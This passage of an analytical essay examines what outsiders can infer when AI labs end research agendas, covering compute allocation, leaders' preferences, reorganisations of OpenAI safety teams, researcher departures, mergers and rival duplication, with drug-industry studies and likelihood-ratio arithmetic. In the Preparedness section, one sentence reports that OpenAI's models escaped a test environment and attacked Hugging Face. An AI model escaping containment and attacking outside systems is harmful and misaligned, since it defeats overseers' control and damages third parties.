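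None of these reasons is evidence about whether a video model can learn how the physical world works, which was the research question behind Sora. OpenAI closed the product but kept at least part of the research agenda. A spokesperson told Axios that the research team would continue to work on simulating the world, now to advance robotics, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* also reported that the team would move to longer-term projects.

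If OpenAI's account of its robotics reorganisation is accurate, the agenda may have ended later for a different reason. The evidence against using video models for robotics would then have come after the app's closure and been unrelated to it. An outsider who took the closure as a negative result would have been partly right, but only by luck.

### When leaders prefer another approach

A popular product ends a research agenda by making another use of the compute more valuable. Leaders can also end an agenda because they value it less than its researchers do. Suppose a researcher values an agenda at 15, the chief scientist values it at 7, and the other use of the compute is worth 12. The agenda survives if the researcher decides and ends if the chief scientist does. In a frontier lab, a few people make that decision, and their prior beliefs about which approaches will work can matter as much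 as any experiment.

Jerry Tworek led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which solve complex problems step by step, and was part of the core group behind o1 and o3. He left in January 2026 after nearly seven years. In a message to his team, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, the only reason he gave was that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

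Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. They said the leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing LLM architecture was more promising. The sources mentioned no experiment in which Tworek's approach had failed.

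Yann LeCun founded Meta's research lab, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), in 2013, and has long doubted that LLMs can lead to human-level intelligence. *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) draws on interviews with seven former Meta employees. Many of them described a lab in decline that got less compute than the teams building generative AI, even though LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta said it did not comment on compute allocation, and LeCun told Goldman that this was "most definitely not the death of FAIR" but a new beginning.

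By the end of the year, Yann LeCun was leaving Meta. R&D World reported that the company had laid off staff at FAIR while its newer TBD Lab, which builds Meta's next large models, was still hiring. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* cited Bloomberg reports that he had struggled to get money for fundamental research. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarised an interview in which he explained his departure mostly as a scientific disagreement. He called LLMs a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, described Meta's new AI recruits as "completely LLM-pilled" and said that staying had become "politically difficult".

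LeCun is continuing his agenda at a new company, with Meta as a partner. The company is building on V-JEPA, a design he created at Meta that learns from video and spatial data instead of text alone. If Meta had a private negative result about V-JEPA, LeCun would probably have known, yet he is basing a company on it. He acknowledges that there may be "an obstacle we're not seeing yet". Meta says it remains committed to FAIR, so it is unclear whether it has ended its own work on the agenda.

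Meta's LLM work suggests how strongly leaders' preferences can outweigh results. LeCun said that the team behind Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, had "fudged" its test results, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. But Meta kept building LLMs because Zuckerberg still believed in them, hiring new people at great expense and starting work on two more generative models.

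Losing a contest for compute does not necessarily mean that an approach was worse. In 2023, according to a report by The Information that Goldman cites, many of the researchers behind Meta's first Llama model left after fighting over compute with another Meta team that was working on a rival model. Meta eventually abandoned the rival model, and Llama made the company a serious competitor.

### Noise or compressed evidence

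A leader's preference might be noise, the product of where that person trained and what happened to work early in their career. It might also reflect real evidence, since someone who has watched hundreds of experiments can have a good sense of what will work without being able to list the results behind it. If so, outsiders should treat the leader's decision to drop an agenda as some evidence against it, even though nobody can point to a negative result.

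Suppose a leader judges an agenda correctly with probability *a*, whether or not the agenda is promising. The leader then rejects an unpromising agenda with probability *a* and a promising one with probability 1 − *a*, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of *a*/(1 − *a*) in favor of the agenda being unpromising. This ratio is 1 at 50% accuracy, 1.5 at 60%, and 4 at 80%.

Labs have not published the records needed to estimate a, but agreement between experts gives a clue. Two judges who are each right with probability a, and who make their mistakes independently, give the same verdict with probability a² + (1 − a)². They agree 68% of the time if their accuracy is 80%, but only 52% of the time if it is 60%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. High agreement would not prove that judges were accurate, since they might share a fashionable mistake. But if experts hardly agree about the same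 proposals, they cannot all be good at judging them.

Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications and found that two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications.

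However, the applications were all fairly strong, since all had eventually won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that agreement can easily vanish among strong applications even when reviewers agree well about applications in general. Across the full range of submissions to two funders, they estimated reliability at above 0.6, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Reviewers can apparently tell good proposals from bad ones but struggle to rank the good ones.

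Disputes over frontier agendas probably resemble the harder task. If Tworek or LeCun was prepared to leave a job for an agenda, a leading researcher had already judged it promising, and the chief scientist or chief executive was choosing among strong candidates. If so, a leader's accuracy may not be far above 50%. Even if leaders were right 60% of the time, an outsider who started at even odds should be only 60% confident that a dropped agenda does not work, compared with 91% if it ended because of its results.

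Lab leaders could reply that they see unpublished experiments, while grant reviewers see only a written plan. Labs do run many experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a small part of R&D compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and it notes that frontier companies spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work. If a leader rejects an agenda because of such experiments, the decision is based on evidence, even if the leader calls it a preference.

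The reply works best for approaches that a lab has tested at a reasonable scale, and is much weaker when the lab has refused the compute for the test. If the reports about Tworek are accurate, Pachocki would have seen plenty of results on LLMs and far fewer on Tworek's approach to continual learning. Good LLM results are a reason to give LLMs more compute, just as a popular product is. They raise the value of the alternative from 5 to 12 but leave the other agenda's chance of success at 40%.

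## Reorganisations and the departure of key researchers

Unlike a chief scientist's refusal to give an agenda compute, a reorganisation can end an agenda without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose seven researchers work on an agenda under one director. The company merges two divisions, and the director no longer attends the meetings where leaders divide up the compute. Her researchers join seven different teams. Each new manager has targets to meet and knows little about the old work, so he asks the new arrival to help with those targets, and continuing the agenda is no longer anyone's job.

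If each researcher has a 30% chance of continuing the old work, and the agenda needs at least three of them, it has about a 65% chance of ending. That chance is the same whether or not the agenda is promising, because none of the seven managers looked at its results. For an outsider who knows that such a reorganisation took place, n is therefore about 0.65. With the earlier values of b and g, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

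When a reorganisation or a departure ends an agenda, outsiders have little to find, because the lab has no final result to publish and no decision to announce. Its papers on the subject stop, as they would if the lab had a negative result that it kept private.

### Mission Alignment

In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up the seven-person team and moved its members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganisation".

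The team's closure looks like a clear case of a research agenda ending for reasons other than failure, but only if the team had a research agenda. Its name is ambiguous, because "alignment" usually refers to AI models but can also mean keeping a company true to its mission. Platformer describes the second kind of work. OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. A spokesperson called the team a support function that helped employees and the public understand that mission and the effects of AI, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI dismette il team sulla missione aziendale*.

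Other reports describe the team as a safety team. Panda wrote that OpenAI had formed it to keep its models safe and aligned with human values, and counted it as the second core safety unit the company had closed. The writer of a Gizmodo timeline called it the apparent successor to the Superalignment team but warned that he might be missing details. 吕 (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, that Achiam's new post gave him no power to review products before launch. That suggests he previously had some say over product safety, though reviewing launches is not research either.

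Platformer first reported the closure, and its description of the team is consistent with OpenAI's. Panda relied on Platformer for the news and cited no separate evidence about what the team did. OpenAI has a reason to play down the closure of anything with "alignment" in its name. Still, the team most likely did little or no technical alignment research, so its closure is not evidence about any technical approach. An outsider who counted it as OpenAI's second retreat from alignment research would have misclassified the event before estimating a likelihood ratio.

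OpenAI said that the team's work would continue across the company, but did not say which divisions its members had joined. Companies often say that the work will continue when they break up a team, and it may be true. But this would leave the team's members in the same position as the seven researchers above, who were allowed to continue their work but not required to.

### Preparedness

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, though the closure is disputed. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described the move as part of a wider restructuring.

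"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

As Constantin pointed out, nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned the work to different people by subject. The two accounts differ only over whether people who work on separate subjects under the same boss are still a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

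The reporting lines above the team had also just changed. Earlier in July Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems for two years, announced that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Jain became interim head of safety systems. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, was still OpenAI's head of preparedness at that point, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted. By mid-August he had moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos.

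Within about a month, the safety teams had a new head and a new vice-president above her, and the person in charge of preparedness had a narrower job. This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible for work that fits under one subject, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but not who is responsible for research on how risks combine, unless Jain takes it on herself. Constantin similarly wrote that no single team now held the whole picture.

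Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the reorganisation would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalistech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Chen had given much the same reason for the July changes. A few weeks before the reorganisation, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Brockman did say that the company needed "more robust" safeguards. Leaders could have concluded from the attack that the team had failed. But if the incident did influence them, they seem to have drawn a lesson about where safety staff should sit in the company, not about any method of assessing risk.

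### AGI Readiness

A second reorganisation can end work that survived the first. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on "AGI readiness", meaning how prepared the company and the rest of the world were to develop and govern increasingly capable AI. He resigned in October 2024 after six years, and OpenAI broke up his team. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the others joined other teams. Brundage said he was working with Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was building.

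OpenAI closed Mission Alignment about 16 months later. In July 2026 Achiam announced he was leaving the company too. According to 吕, he gave no specific reason and said he could pursue the same mission outside a frontier lab. Any readiness project that had moved to Mission Alignment had therefore lost two teams and two sponsors in under two years, without anyone having to judge it.

Brundage's reasons for leaving had little to do with whether the work was succeeding. He thought he would have more impact as an independent policy researcher and wanted more freedom to publish. He accepted that a company should have some limits on publication, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also said he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. A sceptical reader could infer that they were not listening, which would make his departure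 a case of leaders' preference.

He partly resumed his work in January 2026, when he launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. Its scope is narrower than that of his team at OpenAI. Because this is policy work, "promising" means something like "would help governments and companies prepare", which is hard to test.

### Mergers

When two labs merge, they may drop one of two competing programmes. Suppose each programme has an even chance of being promising, independently of the other. The merged lab keeps only the better one, or tosses a coin if they are equally good. A promising programme then ends only if the other is also promising and wins the toss, which has a probability of 25%. An unpromising one ends 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, even though the lab never makes a mistake. If the lab instead chooses by which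 founder has more influence, the ratio is 1.

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, saying this would pool their talent and computing power. Each lab had been building its own large language models, including Brain's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. The merged lab concentrated on a new family, Gemini. The older lines ended, but this was not evidence against large language models, because Gemini continued the same approach with more resources.

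### What leaves with one person

When a researcher leaves, a lab keeps the code and the results, but some of what the person knew was never written down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. A researcher joining an AI lab can at least run the original code, but may still not know which experiments failed because of a bug and which failed because the idea was bad.

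A senior researcher also argues for an agenda in meetings that its other researchers do not attend, as Ilya Sutskever did for Superalignment. People follow colleagues they want to work with. In August 2024, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joined Anthropic, where Jan Leike already worked. According to Fortune (2024), Schulman said he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he expected his old teams to thrive without him. Each such move makes the new lab more attractive to the next person and the old one less so.

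The effect of a departure on the work left behind is hard to measure, because people may leave when the work is already going badly. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying deaths. They identified 112 eminent life scientists who had died prematurely and unexpectedly, and compared these scientists' co-authors with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who were still alive. After a death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

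The loss was greatest among co-authors who worked on similar topics, and having worked nearby mattered much less. This suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas more than the help of a nearby colleague.

A fall of 5% to 8% would not usually end an agenda by itself. In the earlier example, a lab dropped any agenda worth less than 12 per unit of compute. A 7% loss would reduce an agenda worth 12.5 to about 11.6, so the lab would drop it, but it would keep one worth 15. However, the 5% to 8% figure is an average over all of a co-author's work, including projects unrelated to the dead scientist, and it excludes the papers the scientist would have written. A small lab team working full-time on its leader's idea would probably lose more if the leader left.

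*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a later study, examined something closer to an agenda, the subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists were active when they died. Afterwards, their collaborators published less in those subfields, while scientists who had never worked with them published about 8% more. These outsiders took over the subfields with other ideas, drawing on different earlier research and producing a disproportionate number of highly cited papers.

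The scientists' deaths were unrelated to the quality of their ideas, so the decline among their collaborators shows that losing a leader slows work whatever its merits. A leader's departure can therefore end an agenda without being evidence that the agenda failed. However, the newcomers' success suggests that some of the eminent scientists had kept better ideas out. A lab that drops an agenda after its leader leaves may occasionally be making room for better ideas too.

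Unlike death, resignation is a choice, and researchers may resign because their agenda is faltering. Studies of researchers' deaths show how much a departure can harm an agenda, but they cannot show how many researchers leave AI labs for reasons unrelated to their results.

### How many people left OpenAI

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who had left included Schulman, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu.

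This count comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who was an open critic of the company and had left before several of the people he counted. But Goldman named eight departed researchers besides Sutskever and Leike, so there is little doubt about the scale of the losses.

Suppose that an agenda depended on one of the 30, and that the people who left were no more likely to have unpromising agendas than those who stayed. The chance of losing that person was 14 in 30, or 47%. If the agenda could not continue without them, n was at least 0.47 for those few months alone, and the likelihood ratio was at most about 1.5. For an agenda that needed two of the 30, the chance of losing at least one was 72%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

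The real ratios were probably higher, since some agendas can survive the loss of any one person. Kokotajlo said some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He could not speak for everyone, but he suspected many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it. That view is a judgement about the company, and it is little evidence of whether, for example, weak-to-strong generalisation works.

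Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, which fits Brundage's complaint about constraints. If both are right, outsiders may also be wrong about whether OpenAI has ended an agenda, because it may only have stopped publishing on it.

OpenAI went through another wave of departures in the summer of 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left or announced their departures by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. One of Axios's sources called the summer's executive departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, but the Axios article was mainly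 about commercial executives and gave no example of failed research. If a safety agenda at OpenAI goes quiet over the following year, the silence will be very weak evidence against it.

### The researchers who founded Anthropic

At the end of 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Accounts of the split differ, but the disagreement was about how OpenAI was run. Anthropic has disputed a report that the group first tried to remove Sam Altman over safety concerns.

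The departures affected two of OpenAI's agendas differently. Chris Olah had led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced how simple features, such as curves, combine into more complex ones in networks that recognise images. Olah then co-founded Anthropic. By the end of 2021, Anthropic had published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, which applied the same approach to small language models.

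Some of Olah's co-authors stayed at OpenAI after he left, and the company continued some interpretability work. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to describe what individual neurons in an older model responded to. But OpenAI had published little on interpretability in the previous two years. An outsider in 2022 might have concluded that the company had found the approach disappointing, when Olah, its leading advocate, was expanding the same work at a new company.

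The other agenda was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Amodei had helped develop it, and OpenAI continued it without a pause after he left. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, described the result in 2022. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method later that year. Anthropic pursued the same agenda at the same time.

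Human feedback made OpenAI's products better, so others there still backed it after Amodei left. Interpretability depended much more on the people who believed in it. Agendas in the same lab can therefore differ in how much they rely on particular people. A departure is a more plausible explanation for an agenda's end when the agenda doesn't support a product, as is the case for much of safety research.

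### Geoffrey Irving and debate

Geoffrey Irving has pursued one research agenda, debate, at three organisations. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at OpenAI, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge could reach the right answer on questions too hard for the judge to settle alone.

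OpenAI kept working on debate for a time after Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019. Beth Barnes and Christiano ran experiments there with human debaters, and their *Debate update* reported a serious difficulty in December 2020. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater would know that the conclusion was wrong but could not show the judge why. Christiano left OpenAI the following month.

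Two causes could explain why OpenAI did less work on debate after 2020. It had lost two of the three people who proposed the idea, and the third, Amodei, was leaving to found Anthropic. It also had a negative result, which was published. Outsiders can't cleanly separate these causes, and both may have contributed.

Later work elsewhere suggests that the difficulty was an obstacle rather than a refutation. At DeepMind, Irving worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras to design debates that an honest system could win without vastly more computation than its opponent (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023). By 2024 he had moved to the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers returned to the problem of hidden flaws and proved that a new form of debate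 avoids it under certain assumptions. It is not yet known whether real AI systems meet those assumptions.

DeepMind also kept working on debate after Irving left. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. On other tasks it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

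Irving took part in the decisions to pursue debate at OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, so these are far from three independent judgements that it was worth pursuing. DeepMind's work on debate after he left is better evidence, because the lab carried on without the agenda's main advocate.

### When the work resumes elsewhere

A departing researcher knows the lab's unpublished results and can choose whether to resume the agenda. Suppose such researchers restart 60% of promising agendas and 30% of unpromising ones. Suppose also that an outsider has established that the departure alone ended an agenda, which leaves her probability that it is unpromising at 50%. That probability should fall to 33% if the researcher restarts the work and rise to 64% if not.

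These percentages are illustrative. Attachment to an old idea would bring them closer to 50%, as would practical obstacles, since a new employer may have other priorities or too little compute. Outsiders also need to allow enough time for new work to appear. Four years passed between Irving's departure from OpenAI and his 2023 paper on debate at DeepMind, so a year or two without a publication is weak evidence that a researcher has given up.

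## Rival labs doing the same work

When researchers take an agenda to another lab, the lab they left has a new rival doing the same work. Its leaders may decide the agenda is no longer worth continuing, especially if the rival is succeeding. This differs from a reorganisation or a compute shortage, which can end an agenda whatever its merits. A lab that gives up because a rival has made the approach work is dropping a promising agenda, so its exit can be evidence *for* the approach. Moscarini and Squintani's model of a race excludes this case, because the first success ends the race for everyone.

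Suppose that over two years duplication ends 60% of promising agendas but only 5% of unpromising ones, because rivals seldom succeed with an approach that doesn't work. If duplication does not end an agenda, negative results end an unpromising one with probability b = 0.3 and a promising one with probability g = 0.05. The chances that an agenda ends are then

unpromising: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335

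promising: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.62

The likelihood ratio is 0.335/0.62, or about 0.54. Because it is below 1, an outsider who started at 50% should lower her probability that the agenda is unpromising to 35%.

With 1,000 promising and 1,000 unpromising agendas, labs would drop 650 because of duplication, 600 of them promising. They would drop 305 because of negative results, 285 of them unpromising. Duplication is therefore evidence that a dropped agenda was promising, and negative results are evidence that it wasn't, but duplication ends more agendas.

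The 60% is illustrative, and with the other numbers unchanged, the ratio falls below 1 only if duplication ends more than 30% of promising agendas. The result also depends on whether the rival is succeeding or merely working on the same thing. If labs drop agendas whenever a rival has a large programme on the same topic, duplication might end 30% of promising agendas and 30% of unpromising ones. The ratio would then be 1.5, so duplication would weaken the evidence of failure without reversing it.

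An outsider can also count a rival's success twice. If the rival has already published a convincing result, the outsider should have raised her estimate of the agenda's promise when she read it, so another lab's exit adds little evidence. An exit is most useful as evidence for the agenda when the lab that quits knows more about the rival's progress than she does, perhaps because it has hired some of the rival's researchers.

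### Drugs aimed at proven targets

Drug development has better records of duplicated work than AI does. A drug acts on a *target*, a molecule in the body, and a target is *validated* once there is good evidence that acting on it treats a disease. Phase II trials are usually the first real test of whether a new drug works in patients. *Phase II failures* (Arrowsmith, 2011) reports on drug projects that failed at this stage between 2008 and 2010. Companies ended 25 of them for strategic reasons, and 16 of those involved validated targets.

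One of these targets was factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. In 2008, European regulators approved Bayer's rivaroxaban, which blocks it. A company that dropped its own factor Xa drug the following year would almost certainly still have believed that blocking factor Xa prevents clots, but it might well have doubted that doctors would switch to a later drug that worked no better.

Arrowsmith inferred that some of the 16 projects ended because they offered too little advantage over more advanced drugs. The count would be weaker evidence for this if validated targets were just as common among the drugs that failed because they did not work.

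The 21 projects that ended without explanation are closer to what outsiders see at AI labs. Seventeen of them involved validated targets. Arrowsmith thought some had also failed to show an advantage over a rival. But he warned that a drug aimed at a known target may have a worse balance of benefit and risk in a new group of patients. A validated target therefore makes duplication more plausible but doesn't rule out a bad result.

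### Buying the competing project

A company can also end a duplicate project by buying it. In the early 2000s Questcor had a monopoly in the United States on a type of hormone drug through Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Development then began on a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, for the American market. Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop the drug. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, argued that Questcor had blocked a challenge to its monopoly. An outsider who saw only that work on Synacthen had stopped could easily have concluded that the drug had failed.

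In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for this pattern among more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, following each project from year to year, before and after any sale. They counted a project as overlapping with its buyer's portfolio if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same kind of disease that worked by the same biological mechanism. Nearly a quarter of the projects that changed hands overlapped in this way.

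After a purchase, projects that overlapped with the buyer's own were 23.4% less likely to show development activity in a given year than projects that didn't. The two groups had developed at similar rates before the sale. Overlapping projects were also 20.9% more likely never to show any activity again, which is 14.9 percentage points above the rate of about 71% for the other projects. So only roughly one in six of the overlapping projects that never resumed ended because of the overlap.

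Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the buyers had simply kept the best projects and dropped the rest by looking at purchases of companies that had only one drug, where the buyer had nothing to choose between. The effect was larger there. They also found no sign that buyers with overlapping drugs had bought failing companies cheaply. The effect was concentrated where the buyer faced few competitors and where its own patent had a long time to run, the cases in which a new competitor would cost it most.

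These findings suggest that the buyers were protecting their existing profits. A drug that doesn't work doesn't threaten those profits, so the motive applies mainly to drugs that might succeed. In the earlier merger example, the likelihood ratio was 3 because the lab kept the better of two programmes. Shelving a project because it might succeed lowers the ratio.

Cunningham and colleagues could not observe whether the shelved drugs would have worked. They estimated that only 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were of this kind. They also had to infer most terminations from inactivity, since companies had reported ending only 14% of the projects. Outsiders have the same difficulty telling whether an AI lab has ended a project.

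### Quitting because a rival failed

A rival's failure can end an agenda too. Suppose lab A drops an approach after bad results, and lab B, which was testing the same approach, hears about it and stops. Lab B may have no results of its own, so its exit may add no evidence beyond lab A's results.

When a rival's project fails, a company has one less competitor, which is a reason to continue its own project, but the failure may also show that the technology does not work, which is a reason to stop. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) separates these effects by sorting rival drug projects by disease and biological mechanism. If the failed drug targeted the same disease through a different mechanism, the company has lost a competitor but learned little about its own drug. If it used the same mechanism against a different disease, the company has learned something about the mechanism but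 faces as much competition as before.

He followed 10,639 projects that were in Phase II between 1997 and 2014, where a project is one drug being tested against one disease. For each quarter, he compared projects that had just had news of a rival's exit with projects of the same age, for similar diseases, that had not. The table shows the change in the rate at which companies quit projects within two quarters of the news.

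| Rival project that ended | What changes for the company | Change in its rate of quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, different mechanism | Less competition | No clear change |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Bad news about the mechanism | 17% higher |
| Same disease, same mechanism | Both | 109% higher |

When few companies were working on a disease, they were less likely to quit after a rival with a different mechanism failed, because they had one less competitor. But when the rival shared both disease and mechanism, companies were clearly more likely to quit, because the failure was also evidence against their own approach, and that outweighed the benefit of less competition.

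Two companies might also drop similar drugs at the same time because each saw its own bad results. Krieger checked this by looking only at projects in the early part of Phase II. The median Phase II trial lasted more than two years, so most of these companies could not yet have had their own results. The effect was about the same size, and it remained when he left out projects close to the end of their trials. Quitting also had not increased in the months before the news.

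In the spring of 2018, Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, failed in a trial. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO blocker, saying it did so "in the context of the failure of a competitor's trial". Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO blocker, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal, and cited the emerging data on IDO. Counting the three companies' exits as independent findings would have greatly overstated the evidence, since two of the companies were largely reacting to the third.

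Krieger's estimate gives a rough idea of how much to discount a second exit. If the news raises the rate of quitting by 109%, then 109 of every 209 exits that follow it, or 52%, would not have happened at that time without it. In the earlier two-lab example with n = 0.1, the first exit raised an outsider's probability from 50% to 79%, and an independent second exit raised it to 94%. If 52% of second exits are copies unrelated to the second lab's own results, the second exit should raise it only to 86%, because its likelihood ratio is about 1.6 instead of 3.8.

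However, a lab may weigh its own results before copying a rival's exit. Companies in Phase III, the larger and later trials, did not respond when a rival failed in Phase II, presumably because they trusted their own data more. A lab with strong results would probably carry on too, so copying an exit is at least some evidence that the lab's own results were not strong enough to keep it going.

Lab B may also know why lab A quit. Outsiders can rarely tell whether A had bad results or lost its lead researcher, but B might hear from A's former staff. If B would follow A only after hearing of bad results, B's exit shows that A quit because of them, and an outsider should raise their estimate from 79% to 91%. This holds even if B has run no experiments of its own.

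Krieger estimated that copying accounted for only about 129 of 2,550 drug terminations, or 5%. The share is small mainly because only about one project in ten ever had a rival with the same disease and mechanism fail. Frontier labs often work on very similar approaches, so they may have more chances to copy each other. But drug companies usually have to disclose their trials, while an AI lab can keep a failed experiment secret, which leaves its rivals nothing to copy.

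### When a rival attracts others

Evidence from the drug industry suggests that a rival's progress can attract other companies to an area instead of driving them away. In *Rival Signals and Project Selection*, Markou, Kavadias and Oraiopoulos (2023) studied which projects the top 15 drug companies chose between 1999 and 2016. They found that companies were more likely to select a project when rivals had related projects at a late stage, which signalled that the technology was feasible. They also found that information from rivals led companies to choose more successful drugs, but only once rivals had resolved enough of the uncertainty.

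This is a reason to doubt that duplication ends anything like 60% of promising agendas. A rival's progress reduces what later entrants can gain, but it also makes them more likely to succeed, and drug companies seem often to have decided that starting was still worthwhile. However, a company halfway through an expensive trial may judge a rival's lead differently from one deciding whether to start a project, and the evidence covers only the decision to start.

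Krieger offers another reason for companies to crowd together. A company that expects to learn from its rivals' trials can start a riskier project, because it may be able to stop early and save money. In his data, projects with an above-average number of rivals using the same mechanism were 24% more likely to end in any given quarter. Labs may therefore drop an approach more often when many of them are trying it, partly because they started with riskier projects.

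### Duplication at AI labs

There is little public evidence that frontier labs drop agendas because a rival is doing the same work. In the OpenAI, Google and Meta cases described so far, nobody involved cited a rival's progress on the same agenda as the reason for stopping. Duplication may still have played a part, since companies seldom like to admit that a competitor is ahead. Researchers can also avoid duplication by never starting an agenda, so there is no dropped agenda for anyone to notice.

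In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. Such an exit would be a very good sign for the other project's approach. But the promise concerns a hypothetical rival and does not show how labs treat ordinary research agendas.

Commercial rivalry often makes labs continue or expand work that their rivals are also doing. Google's success with Gemini 3 made OpenAI put more effort into ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic both kept working on human feedback because each needed it for its own products. A lab can't sell a rival's model as its own, so when a rival succeeds with a method that improves products, the lab usually has a reason to adopt it.

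Duplication is a more plausible reason for labs to drop research that they publish and that no product depends on, which includes much work on interpretability and evaluations. If one lab releases a good tool for inspecting models, a second lab gains little by building the same tool. As Olah's interpretability research grew at Anthropic, OpenAI had less reason to rebuild a large programme of its own. Whether this influenced OpenAI's decisions is a guess, and the loss of Olah explains the lull at least as well.

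AI provides better evidence of groups learning from each other's failures. Other groups' failures helped persuade Google DeepMind's researchers to step back from sparse autoencoders. The researchers had also run their own experiments, so their decision was partly independent.

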